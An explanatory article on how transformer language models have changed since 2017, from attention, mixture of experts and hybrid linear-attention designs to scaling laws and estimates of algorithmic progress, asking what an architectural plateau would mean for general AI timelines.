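# Has transformer architecture stopped improving since 2017, and what would that mean for general AI timelines?

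## What is a transformer, and what would a plateau in it mean?

The transformer is a neural network architecture for processing sequences such as text. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are tuned on examples during training. The architecture is the arrangement of the computations that use those numbers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues at Google, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, and nearly all leading language models now descend from it.

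A common argument holds that general AI, meaning AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work, is far off. Its premises are that the transformer architecture has barely changed since 2017 and that general AI needs another change as large as the one the transformer brought. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *New Paradigms Won't Save You* treats a version of this argument as a popular reply to concerns about AI, and counts Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus among the sceptics who think the field went wrong at language models or the transformer. According to the post, LeCun thinks the first general AI may still come from deep learning (neural networks with many layers), while Marcus expects deep learning plus something else. The post argues that the conclusion doesn't follow, because a new paradigm could arrive soon and companies that already own the computing power could scale it up quickly.

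The premises are harder to judge because "barely changed" could refer to the network's layout, its efficiency or what it can do.

### How a transformer turns text into a prediction

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every token that might come next. A token is a word or a piece of one; the 2017 English–German system had a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens. The model first replaces each token with an embedding, a list of 512 numbers that training adjusts. It then adds a second list of 512 numbers that encodes the token's position, because nothing else in the design represents word order.

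These lists then pass through a stack of layers. The original transformer had six layers to read the source sentence and six to write the translation. Most later language models keep only the writing half. Inside a layer, attention moves information between positions, and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately.

For attention, the layer multiplies each position's list by three learned matrices and so produces a query, a key and a value. The query encodes what kind of information is relevant to this position, the key encodes what kind a position has to offer, and the value is the content that gets passed along. The whole operation fits in one line:

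$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all positions, one per row, and d is the length of a key. The product $QK^T$ gives a score for each pair of query and key. For each row of scores, softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive weights that add up to 1.

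In an example with invented numbers and d = 4, the layer is updating "slept" in the text "the cat slept", and the query for "slept" is (2, 0, 1, 1).

| Token | Key | Query × key | Divided by √4 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (1, 0) |
| cat | (1, 0, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (0, 1) |
| slept | (0, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (1, 1) |

The output for "slept" is 0.09 × (1, 0) + 0.67 × (0, 1) + 0.24 × (1, 1) = (0.33, 0.91). Two thirds of the weight falls on "cat", so the verb's new list contains information about its subject.

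Dividing by √d matters for training. Without it, the weight on "cat" would be 0.87, and with longer keys the scores would spread further apart until almost all the weight went to one token. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that the training signal becomes extremely small when this happens. They also ran eight attention operations side by side in each layer, because a single weighted average blurs different kinds of information together.

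The feed-forward network expands each position's 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero and reduces the result back to 512. It holds two thirds of the parameters in a layer of standard proportions, according to the parameter formula in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). Both halves of the layer have a residual connection, which adds their output to their input, so information can travel up the stack largely intact. After the last layer, another matrix and softmax produce the probabilities for the next token.

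### What the LSTM did differently

Before 2017, the leading language models were recurrent networks, especially the LSTM (long short-term memory). An LSTM reads one token at a time and keeps a running state, which is a fixed-length list of numbers. Learned gates control how much of the old state to erase, how much of the new token to add and how much to pass on. Because the state doesn't grow with the text, any information from earlier tokens that the model uses later has to fit into it. A transformer instead keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens and can draw on any of them directly.

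Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on the same data, with contexts of the same length. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of the context as well as the transformers did, but did worse on later ones. This would be expected if the LSTM's fixed-size state were the bottleneck, though the comparison does not rule out other causes.

The larger practical difference was in training. An LSTM needs its state at token 499 to compute its state at token 500, so a text of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 sequential steps, however many processors are available. A transformer layer processes all 1,000 positions in parallel, which suits graphics processors, and its number of sequential steps doesn't grow with the length of the text. Because the training text already exists, the model can make every next-token prediction at once, with a mask hiding the later tokens from each position. When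 it generates new text, it still produces one token at a time.

In English–German translation, the large 2017 transformer scored 28.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, after training for three and a half days on a single machine with eight processors. The best earlier system in the comparison, an ensemble of convolutional networks, scored 26.36. The smaller transformer scored 27.3 with less than a twentieth of the ensemble's training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training).

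Attention compares every position with every other, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length, while a recurrent layer's grows in proportion to the length. At a width of 512, attention needs roughly a tenth as much computation as recurrence for a 50-token sentence, but roughly ten times as much for 5,000 tokens. This made attention well suited to translating sentences, but much of the later design work has aimed at reducing the computation it needs for long documents.

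### What does not count as architecture

A model can also improve without a change to its architecture, through more parameters and training compute, more or better data, a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), post-training that teaches a trained model to follow instructions or reason at length, and access to tools such as a search engine.

Chinchilla is the clearest example of a transformer improving because compute was divided differently between model size and training data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compares it with Gopher, an existing transformer with the same compute budget. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better across a large range of tasks and scored 67.5% on MMLU,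 a broad multiple-choice exam, more than 7 points above Gopher.

Tools can have an even larger effect on particular tasks. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, received a little extra training in using a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It then beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on benchmarks of factual knowledge, arithmetic and questions about dates, as Davidson, Denain and colleagues report in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). They estimate that GPT-3 used 20 times as much training compute as Toolformer, and that the extra training added about 0.1% to Toolformer's training compute.

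Some published measurements combine these categories. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) counts optimisers, learning-rate schedules and the split between model size and data as parts of an "algorithm", along with the architecture. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, uses "software progress" to cover improvements in all of these, plus better data. Fast algorithmic or software progress is therefore not, on its own, evidence of fast architectural progress.

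### Scaling laws and compute-equivalent gain

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its compute, parameters or data. The error in question, the loss, is low when the model gave high probability to the tokens that actually came next. Hoffmann's team proposed a formula with three terms: a floor that reflects the unpredictability of text itself, a penalty for limited size and a penalty for limited data. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. They reconstructed 240 data points from a published chart and obtained

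$$L = 1.8172 + \frac{482.01}{N^{0.3478}} + \frac{2085.43}{D^{0.3658}}$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Their version recommends about 20 tokens per parameter, which is how Hoffmann's team had in fact trained Chinchilla, whereas the original fit implied about 70.

Putting in the two models from above, and then a Chinchilla with ten times the compute shared equally between size and data, gives these rounded figures:

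| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| Chinchilla, 10× compute | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.055 | 0.049 | 1.921 |

A loss of 1.974 is equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely tokens. The data column shows that Gopher was trained on too little data. In the last row, using ten times the compute with the same design removes about a third of the avoidable error. Another tenfold increase would remove about a third of what is left.

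The last row is an illustration, though, and a poor basis for a forecast. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula, when fitted to small training runs, predicted the loss of larger runs less accurately as the gap in compute widened, up to fiftyfold. A loss figure also doesn't show which tasks a model can do.

Scaling laws make it possible to measure the benefit of an invention in compute. Davidson and colleagues define a method's compute-equivalent gain as the estimated compute the old approach would need to match a model trained with the new method, divided by the compute used to train that model. A method that halves the compute needed for a given result therefore has a gain of 2. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier finding that a 2017 transformer matched a 2014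 translation model with one 61st of the compute.

Such a number holds only for a particular benchmark and scale. Davidson's team warn that a method with a gain of 5 on one benchmark may be less useful overall than five times the compute, because many methods help in only one domain. Scale matters just as much for architecture. When Gundlach and colleagues compared small transformers with small LSTMs, the gain was 7.9 at an easy loss target and 29 at a harder one that took more compute to reach. They therefore treat the gain as a function of compute. An improvement is scale-dependent if its gain grows with compute.

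### Three things "plateau" can mean

A design plateau means new models keep roughly the same layout as old ones. An efficiency plateau means new designs bring smaller and smaller compute-equivalent gains. A capability plateau means the systems stop getting better at tasks. The argument from the transformer's age starts from a design plateau but requires something close to a capability plateau, and people who make it usually don't mention the difference.

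The transformer's design can plateau, in a loose sense, while capability keeps rising. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, and Epoch AI describes their algorithms as not very different, apart from a few changes such as a mixture-of-experts layout and other variants of attention. Yet capability rose over roughly the same period. Extra compute does not account for all of that rise, since OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU than GPT-3 did with the same amount of training compute. We can't tell from the GPT-3 comparison whether there is also an efficiency plateau, because data and training methods changed along with the design.

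Even if no new design brings any gain, capability could still rise as long as compute does. Gundlach's team cite an estimate that the compute used to train notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year, and at that pace the tenfold increase in the table takes about 20 months. A sceptic who expects capability to plateau because the design has must therefore also argue that compute or data will run short, or that some ability necessary for general AI does not improve as loss falls. Either could be true, but the transformer's age is not evidence for either.

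People can also mistake growing compute budgets for architectural progress. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, so efficiency measured against an LSTM baseline will rise every year that budgets grow, even if nobody invents anything. Measured against a recent transformer, efficiency could stay flat over the same years.

### General AI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or general AI, has no agreed test. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It measures this with the kinds of tests psychologists give people, organized by the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a standard model of human cognitive abilities. Only a score of 100% counts as general AI. The systems it examined, GPT-4 and GPT-5, had a narrower range of abilities than educated people but far outperformed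 them at some specific tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares rival definitions, identifies long-term memory storage as a prominent deficit in the systems of 2024 and 2025. It also notes that the 2025 definition leaves out autonomous agency and does not state whether success under careful prompting is enough.

Other definitions are based on performance at work. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers, defined high-level machine intelligence as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This standard is much higher in some respects. A system with the mind of a well-educated adult would not meet it if running the system cost more than a human worker's salary, or if the best surgeon could still operate more steadily.

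Wording alone can change the forecast by decades. The same survey asked some respondents about the full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The two conditions are nearly the same, since occupations consist of tasks, but the respondents put full automation much later. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the gap persisted in the 2023 edition, where the combined forecast gave full automation a 50% chance by 2116, about 70 years after high-level machine intelligence. A year earlier, the forecast for full automation had been 2164. The gap is good evidence that a date means little without its definition, and forecasts this unstable don't reliably indicate when anything will happen.

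Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. It differs from general AI in both the margin required and the people it is compared with, so the two could arrive far apart. Being far ahead at a few things does not make an AI superintelligent, just as it did not make GPT-5 a general AI.

The definition of general AI also affects how much an architectural limit would matter. If general AI must have the full range of human cognitive abilities, a gap in just one, such as long-term memory, delays it until that gap is closed, however high the other scores are. If it only has to get the work done, a model that stores notes in an external database might qualify without any change to the network.

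## How has the design of language models changed since 2017?

Developers have kept the transformer's layout and replaced almost every component inside it. The table compares the smaller 2017 transformer, the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the largest open-weight models of 2026, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. The last column is based on the developer's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

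| Part | Transformer, 2017 | GPT-2, 2019 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 65 million | 1.5 billion | 1.6 trillion, of which each token uses 49 billion |
| Layers | 6 for reading, 6 for writing | 48 | 61 |
| Numbers per position | 512 | 1,600 | 7,168, in four parallel streams |
| Longest text | Sentences | 1,024 tokens | 1 million tokens |
| Position | Fixed waves, added to the input | Learned lists, added to the input | Rotation of queries and keys |
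| Normalisation | LayerNorm, after each half of a layer | LayerNorm, before each half | RMSNorm, before each half |
| Attention heads | 8, each with its own keys and values | 25, each with its own keys and values | 128, all with the same keys and values |
| Reach of attention | Every token (only earlier ones when writing) | Every earlier token | The last 128 tokens, plus compressed summaries of the rest |
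| Feed-forward network | One, with ReLU | One, with GELU | 385 experts with SwiGLU, of which each token uses 7 |
| Residual connection | Plain addition | Plain addition | Addition with learned mixing between streams |
| Vocabulary | 37,000 | 50,257 | About 128,000 |

All three models have the same overall design, with embeddings, a stack of layers that pair attention with a feed-forward network, and a final softmax. Training is still mainly next-token prediction, though DeepSeek adds a small module that predicts one token further ahead.

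### Normalisation, position and activation

Normalisation rescales a list of numbers to a standard size so that signals don't explode or fade as they pass through the network. In 2017 it came after the residual addition. A layer computed Norm(x + F(x)), where x is the incoming list and F is either attention or the feed-forward network. The network's main path was therefore rescaled twice per layer, which made deep stacks hard to train. GPT-2 used pre-normalisation, x + F(Norm(x)), so its main path has only additions. It had eight times as many layers as the text-generating half of the 2017 model.

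Most later models also replaced LayerNorm with RMSNorm. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the list and divides by the standard deviation. RMSNorm skips the subtraction:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x)_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j} x_j^2}}$$

Here d is the length of the list and g is a learned scale. With g = 1, the list (1, 7) becomes (0.2, 1.4), whereas LayerNorm would give (−1, 1). Skipping the mean subtraction saves a little computation, and models train about as well without it. DeepSeek also normalises queries and keys just before attention, which keeps the scores from growing too large.

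Position was a harder problem. GPT-2 learned a separate list for each of 1,024 positions, so it had nothing to add to the 1,025th token. Absolute positions are also an awkward fit for language, where the distance between two words usually matters more than where they stand in the document. Rotary position encoding takes the numbers in each query and key in pairs, treats each pair as a point on a plane and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. For a query at position m and a key at position n, the score then depends only on the distance between them:

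$$(R_{m\theta}\,q)\cdot(R_{n\theta}\,k)=q\cdot R_{(n-m)\theta}\,k$$

R is a rotation by the angle in its subscript, and θ differs from pair to pair. DeepSeek-V4 rotates only the last 64 of the 512 numbers in each query and key.

Developers don't agree on whether a model needs position encoding. Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot, has none. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, describes it as the first frontier-level model he knows of that omits position encoding throughout. Alibaba's Qwen team tried removing rotary position encoding from the full-attention layers of their own design, but kept it. According to *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), pretraining went about equally well without it, but after post-training the model was much more likely to keep generating text without stopping.

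In the feed-forward network, the main change is a gate. The 2017 version makes a single expansion and applies ReLU, the cut-off at zero. SwiGLU, which the transformer co-inventor Noam Shazeer proposed in 2020, makes two expansions and multiplies them together entry by entry:

$$\text{FFN}(x)=W_3\big(\text{SiLU}(W_1x)\odot W_2x\big),\qquad \text{SiLU}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

One expansion can therefore scale the entries of the other up or down, depending on the token. The case for this gate is mostly empirical, since networks with it tend to reach a lower loss than networks of the same size without it. However, DeepSeek had to cap the values inside the gate to keep training stable, and its report suggests replacing SwiGLU with a function that takes less compute and has no exponentials or division.

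### Mixture of experts

In an ordinary feed-forward network, every token uses every parameter, so doubling the network's size doubles the computation per token. A mixture of experts weakens that link. It replaces the single network with many smaller ones, the experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. In most layers of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, this works as follows:

1. A router compares the token's list with a learned list for each of 384 experts and gives each expert a positive score.
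2. It adds a correction to each score and selects the six experts with the highest totals.
3. Those six process the token, as does one shared expert that processes every token.
4. The layer adds up the outputs of the selected experts, weighted by their uncorrected scores, and includes the shared expert's output. An expert with a score of 0.9 counts one and a half times as much as one with 0.6.
5. After each training step, the training program lowers the correction for experts that received too many tokens and raises it for those that received too few.

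The corrections matter because an expert that is chosen often gets more training, which tends to make it better and lead to it being chosen even more. Without them, a few experts could end up processing nearly all the tokens while the processors that hold the others sit idle. The first three layers avoid the problem by using a fixed formula to assign experts based on the token's identity.

The sizes in the report explain the gap between total and active parameters. Each expert has three matrices of 7,168 by 3,072 numbers, or about 66 million parameters. With 385 experts in each of 61 layers, the experts contain about 1.55 trillion of the model's 1.6 trillion parameters. A token passes through seven experts per layer, which together have about 28 billion parameters across all layers. Attention and the other components bring the active total to 49 billion, but all 1.6 trillion parameters still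 take up memory. Kimi K3 is similarly sparse. Its model card, Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, lists 896 experts with 16 selected per token, and 104 billion active parameters out of 2.8 trillion.

Routing makes training less stable. DeepSeek traced sudden jumps in the loss to extreme values in the expert layers, which the router seemed to amplify. Choosing experts with a slightly older copy of the parameters helped, but DeepSeek's researchers say they don't fully understand why. The idea of expert layers is as old as the transformer. *The novelty exposed* (2026), a study of 40 technical reports on open-weight models, cites a 2017 paper that tested them on language modelling and translation.

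### The memory cost of attention

The keys and values that a transformer keeps while it generates text are called the key-value cache, which grows with every token. Consider a model with 80 layers and 64 attention heads per layer, where each key and each value has 128 numbers and each number takes 16 bits, or two bytes:

$$2 \times 80 \times 64 \times 128 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 2.6 \text{ MB per token}$$

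The first 2 is there because the model stores both a key and a value. At 131,072 tokens, roughly the length of a long novel, the cache for a single user takes 344 GB, more than four processors with 80 GB of memory each can hold. The processors also have to reread the cache for every token they generate, so a large cache makes generation slow as well as expensive.

Multi-query attention, which Shazeer proposed in 2019, gives all heads in a layer the same keys and values while each head keeps its own queries. This shrinks the cache 64-fold in the example but can reduce quality, because the heads no longer have separate representations of the text. Grouped-query attention is a compromise in which each group of heads shares one set of keys and values. Latent attention instead stores a short, compressed list of numbers for each token, from which learned matrices can reconstruct different keys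 and values for each head. The last row below assumes a list of 512 numbers.

| Design | Stored per token in each layer | All 80 layers, per token | At 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate keys and values for 64 heads | 64 keys, 64 values | 2.6 MB | 344 GB |
| Grouped-query, 8 groups | 8 keys, 8 values | 328 KB | 43 GB |
| Multi-query | 1 key, 1 value | 41 KB | 5.4 GB |
| Latent | 1 list of 512 numbers | 82 KB | 10.7 GB |

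DeepSeek-V4 shares a single set of keys and values across all 128 attention heads, and uses the same list of numbers as both key and value. It also merges neighbouring tokens into single cache entries. DeepSeek estimates that, for a million tokens, this cache is about 2% of the size a common grouped-query design would need.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the company's next model reduced the cache further, to 890 bytes per token, 437 times smaller than in DeepSeek's first model. At 131,072 tokens, the first model's cache takes about 51 GB and the new one's takes 0.12 GB. These figures leave out a small cache for the most recent tokens. Some of the saving comes from storing numbers with 4 bits, which is not a change of architecture, and much of the rest comes from layers that reuse the cache of an earlier layer.

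DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also brings back a version of the 2017 transformer's split between reading and writing. Its upper 20 layers take their long-range keys and values from the output of the lower 20, so most of a prompt can skip the upper half. It uses 8 billion parameters per token to read and 16 billion to write. Unlike the 2017 transformer's reading half, the lower half can't look ahead in the text.

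### Sparse attention

Another problem with long texts is that attention compares each token with every earlier one, even when the cache is smaller. Sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones. The simplest version uses a sliding window over the most recent tokens, while newer designs learn which distant tokens to include.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro alternates between two kinds of attention layer. Its *compressed sparse* layers merge every 4 tokens into one entry. A small scoring network, the indexer, rates every entry against the current token, and the layer attends only to the 1,024 highest-rated entries. Its *heavily compressed* layers merge every 128 tokens into one entry and attend to all the entries. Both kinds also attend to the last 128 tokens uncompressed. At the end of a million-token text, a compressed sparse layer attends to 1,152 items and a heavily compressed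 layer to about 7,900, while the 2017 design would attend to a million. The indexer still rates 250,000 entries, but it uses 4-bit arithmetic, which takes little compute.

The Qwen team added sparse attention to an existing model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, near the end of pretraining. They first trained the indexer, which selects tokens for each query, for 1,000 steps to match the model's full attention. They then trained the whole model for 8,000 steps with each query limited to about 2,048 selected tokens. The sparse version averaged 76.8 across eight general benchmarks, against 75.9 for the full-attention version. On RULER, a test of finding information in long texts, it scored 93.0 against 90.1 for texts of more than 512,000 tokens.

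A model can do better when it attends to less text. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, note that more candidates can mean more interference, which makes the relevant passage harder to pick out. Sparse attention hasn't solved this, though. On a harder test of telling eight similar passages apart, the sparse-attention Qwen model's score fell from 96 at 128,000 tokens to 26 at a million. The version with full attention fell further, to 21. A million-token limit is therefore a poor guide to how much text a model can use well.

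### Linear attention and hybrid models

Linear attention does away with the growing cache. Each head keeps a matrix of fixed size, the state, that associates keys with values. In the simplest version, the layer adds every new key-value pair to the state, and pairs with similar keys gradually blur together. Gated DeltaNet, the linear layer in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, instead corrects what the state already contains. For each token t it computes

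$$\tilde S=\alpha_t S_{t-1},\qquad e_t=v_t-\tilde S^{\top}k_t,\qquad S_t=\tilde S+\beta_t\,k_t e_t^{\top},\qquad y_t=S_t^{\top}q_t$$

The layer first multiplies the old state S by a factor α between 0 and 1. It then looks up the scaled state's value for the new key k and subtracts it from the actual value v to get the error e. It writes a fraction β of that error into the state, then uses the query q to read out the result y.

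Suppose the state gives the value (2, 4) for the key (1, 0), and a new token has the same key but the value (3, 1). With α = 0.9 and β = 0.5, the faded state gives (1.8, 3.6), so the error is (1.2, −2.6). The layer adds half of this error, and the state now gives (2.4, 2.3) for this key. Adding the new value to the old one would have given (5, 5), which is far from both.

The state's size limits how much it can retain. If each key and value has 128 numbers, the state contains 16,384 numbers per head. An ordinary attention head could store the keys and values of only 64 tokens in the same space. A linear layer has to fit the whole text into that space, even when the text is a million tokens long.

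An LSTM has the same kind of bottleneck, but linear layers avoid its slow, step-by-step training. The gates in an LSTM depend on its previous output, whereas α and β in Gated DeltaNet depend only on the layer's input, and each new state is a linear function of the old one. Processors can therefore combine two successive updates into one before they know the starting state, which lets them process many parts of a text in parallel.

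Later versions control the fading more finely. Kimi Delta Attention, the linear layer in Kimi K3, fades each row of the state at its own rate, so it can preserve some information while discarding the rest. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) shows that its rule reduces to Gated DeltaNet's when all the rates are equal. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the report on another model with this layer, compares the two in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters. Switching from Gated DeltaNet to Kimi Delta Attention lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 points.

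Since a fixed-size state can't preserve every detail, developers combine linear layers with attention layers in hybrid models. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that one layer in four uses full attention in Qwen3.5. *TinyCeNN-LM* (2026) lists six evenly spaced full-attention layers among the 24 layers of the smallest version. Kimi K3 has 69 linear layers and 24 with latent attention. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) calculates a median full-attention share of one quarter across seven hybrid models from 2026.

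Earlier hybrids were less uniform. Jamba, for example, had about one attention layer for every seven state-space layers. State-space layers also carry a fixed-size state, but their update rule comes from the mathematics of dynamical systems. According to *What Broke & Why*, a 7:1 ratio harms recall and a 1:1 ratio wastes cache memory.

The Qwen team tested whether the hybrid design reduces quality. They trained three 25-billion-parameter models on 480 billion tokens. One used full attention in every layer, and the other two used it in every fourth layer, with either sliding windows or Gated DeltaNet in the rest. Average scores over nine benchmarks were 49.9 for full attention, 51.2 for the sliding-window hybrid and 53.8 for the Gated DeltaNet hybrid, which beat full attention on every benchmark except one coding test. This suggests that linear layers can improve quality as well as save memory,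 but it is a single comparison by a company that had already adopted the design, using models far smaller than the largest ones. The team also cautions that the results don't isolate which component caused the improvement.

*What Broke & Why* makes a stronger claim, that the linear layers are the backbone of Qwen3.5. Removing them multiplied perplexity (e to the power of the loss) by more than 35,000, while removing the attention layers multiplied it by about 82. This comparison is less informative than it looks, because the model has three times as many linear layers as attention layers, and because a network that has learned to rely on a component will fail without it, even if it could have learned to do the same job another way.

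### Wider residual connections and lookup tables

The residual connection stayed the same for longer than most other parts. In a standard transformer, all layers add their output to a single list of numbers, so information from an early layer has to compete with everything that later layers add. Hyper-connections give the model several parallel lists, or streams, and let it learn how to use them:

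$$X_{l+1}=B_l X_l + C_l\,F_l(A_l X_l)$$

X contains the streams, A combines them into the input of layer F, C distributes the layer's output among them, and B mixes the streams. The mixing can make training unstable because small effects compound across layers. If B enlarged the signal by 10% per layer, the signal would grow about 335-fold over 61 layers. DeepSeek-V4, which has four streams, therefore requires the entries of B to be non-negative and every row and column to sum to 1. B can then move information between streams but can't amplify the signal.

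Qwen3.8-Flash-Next also has four streams but drops the mixing matrix and puts a learned gate on what each layer reads. In a test with models of 25 billion parameters, this design reduced the loss from 1.617 to 1.590 and raised the average benchmark score from 50.9 to 54.7. In an intermediate version from the same test, the Qwen team let the model adjust its reading and writing weights to the input. The loss fell by only 0.002, but the benchmark average rose by 2 points, so loss alone can understate an improvement.

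Kimi K3 takes a third approach, attention residuals, in which attention scores determine how much each layer draws from the outputs of earlier layers. Raschka puts the overhead at about 4% in training and 2% in use, for a small but consistent improvement. In the Qwen team's comparison, the full version of attention residuals and the team's own gated streams both reached a loss of 1.762, compared with 1.789 for the ordinary residual connection. More than one way of changing this part of the network therefore seems to produce a real gain.

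Some recent models also have large lookup tables. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next holds 51 billion parameters in tables indexed by short sequences of tokens, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has similar tables with 196 billion. Looking up an entry takes almost no computation, and the tables can sit in ordinary computer memory. The Qwen team found that larger tables kept lowering the loss while benchmark scores levelled off.

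### Refinement or replacement?

All this can reasonably be seen as the refinement of one design. DeepSeek says V4 retains the transformer architecture. Most of the new components replace an old one, and developers usually assemble them from earlier research. *The novelty exposed* makes this point about Llama, Meta's 2023 model family, which combined existing ideas and became a common starting point for other open models. Raschka describes Kimi K3 as essentially a scaled-up version of a model Moonshot had released the year before, and most of its new parts as ways to make it cheaper to run.

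The defining feature of the 2017 design was that every layer used attention to let each token draw directly on all the others. Many recent models no longer do this. As *TokenGate* (2026) points out, the linear layers in Qwen3.5 have no attention weights at all. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro (November 2026) replaced the 24 full-attention layers of Kimi K3 with sparse ones, so none of its layers use full attention.

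| Model | Linear layers | Layers with sparse or compressed attention | Layers that attend to every earlier token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0 | 0 | 48 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 18 | 0 | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | 69 | 0 | 24 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 69 | 24 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 | 61 | 0 |

The transformer's overall layout has therefore barely changed, but the way current models move information through a text has changed more. Hybrid models have replaced attention in three quarters of their layers with a form of recurrence, which attention was supposed to make unnecessary. Every model in the table still uses some attention, however. Tan and colleagues examined 59 releases from 14 model families and found that designs remain varied, but that direct retrieval of stored tokens persists in high-performing models. The Qwen team kept some attention layers because no state of fixed size can reproduce that retrieval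 exactly.

This evidence comes almost entirely from companies that publish their designs, which the leading closed laboratories rarely do. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) lists even the parameter counts of five Claude models and Grok 4 as unknown. Tan and colleagues mark the architectures of such models as undisclosed rather than guess. A closed laboratory could therefore be using a very different design, but DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro was only about three to six months behind the best closed models in reasoning. A secret architecture that improved on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM would probably have produced a larger gap, although differences in data and computing power make this uncertain.

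## How much of the gain in training efficiency came from architecture?

The switch from LSTMs to transformers probably brought most of the gain in training efficiency that anyone has traced to particular changes between the early 2010s and 2023. Developers have replaced most of the transformer's parts since 2017, and these later changes seem to have cut the compute needed for training by a factor of between two and five. Both estimates are rough, and the one for the switch to transformers relies on experiments with models thousands of times smaller than the leading ones.

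### The historical record

Ho and colleagues worked from published results. They collected more than 400 language models that researchers had tested on three standard collections of text (WikiText-103, WikiText-2 and Penn Treebank), and had enough information to use about 231 of them. The models date from 2012 to 2023. Newer models were usually larger as well as better designed, so a direct comparison would have mixed up the two causes. The team therefore fitted a scaling law with an extra factor for time:

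$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}\,e^{-g(Y-Y_0)} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\,e^{-h(Y-Y_0)}$$

This is the Chinchilla formula for the loss L of a model with N parameters and D training tokens, with exponential factors added. Y is the publication date, Y₀ is a reference year, and the fit determines the remaining constants. The exponential factors shrink the penalties for limited size and data a little every year, as if each parameter and token had become more useful.

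The rate of progress in using data is h/β, where h measures how quickly the loss falls from year to year at a fixed amount of data, and β measures how much extra data reduces the loss. A small β makes the rate higher because it would take a lot of extra data to match one year of better methods. The same reasoning applies to parameters, and the two rates add up to a rate for compute.

On this measure, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months. In the March 2024 preprint, Ho and colleagues reported a range of 5 to 14 months, a 95% interval from their preferred formula alone. In the peer-reviewed version, they gave 2 to 22 months, a 90% interval that also covers the other formulas they tried. The wider range is better, because nobody knows which formula is right and several fitted the data almost equally well. At the fast end of that range, compute needs would fall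 64-fold a year, which even the team finds hard to believe, and at the slow end they would fall by about a third.

The best-known number from this work is a 22,000-fold total gain between 2014 and 2023. It comes from extending the trend, since halving the compute needed every 7.5 months gives 14.4 halvings in nine years. Ho and colleagues caution that they don't see even a 10,000-fold gain in their data. Early researchers rarely trained language models with huge amounts of compute, so there are no old models trained with enough compute to compare with new ones.

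Compute budgets grew about a million-fold over the same period, more than the gain from algorithms. The team used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide the credit for better predictions. The method adds the causes of an improvement one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one contributes. More compute and data accounted for 60–95% of the improvement and better algorithms for 5–40%. Between a transformer from 2018 and GPT-3, for example, a larger model accounted for 63%, more data for 30% and more efficient use of data for 7%.

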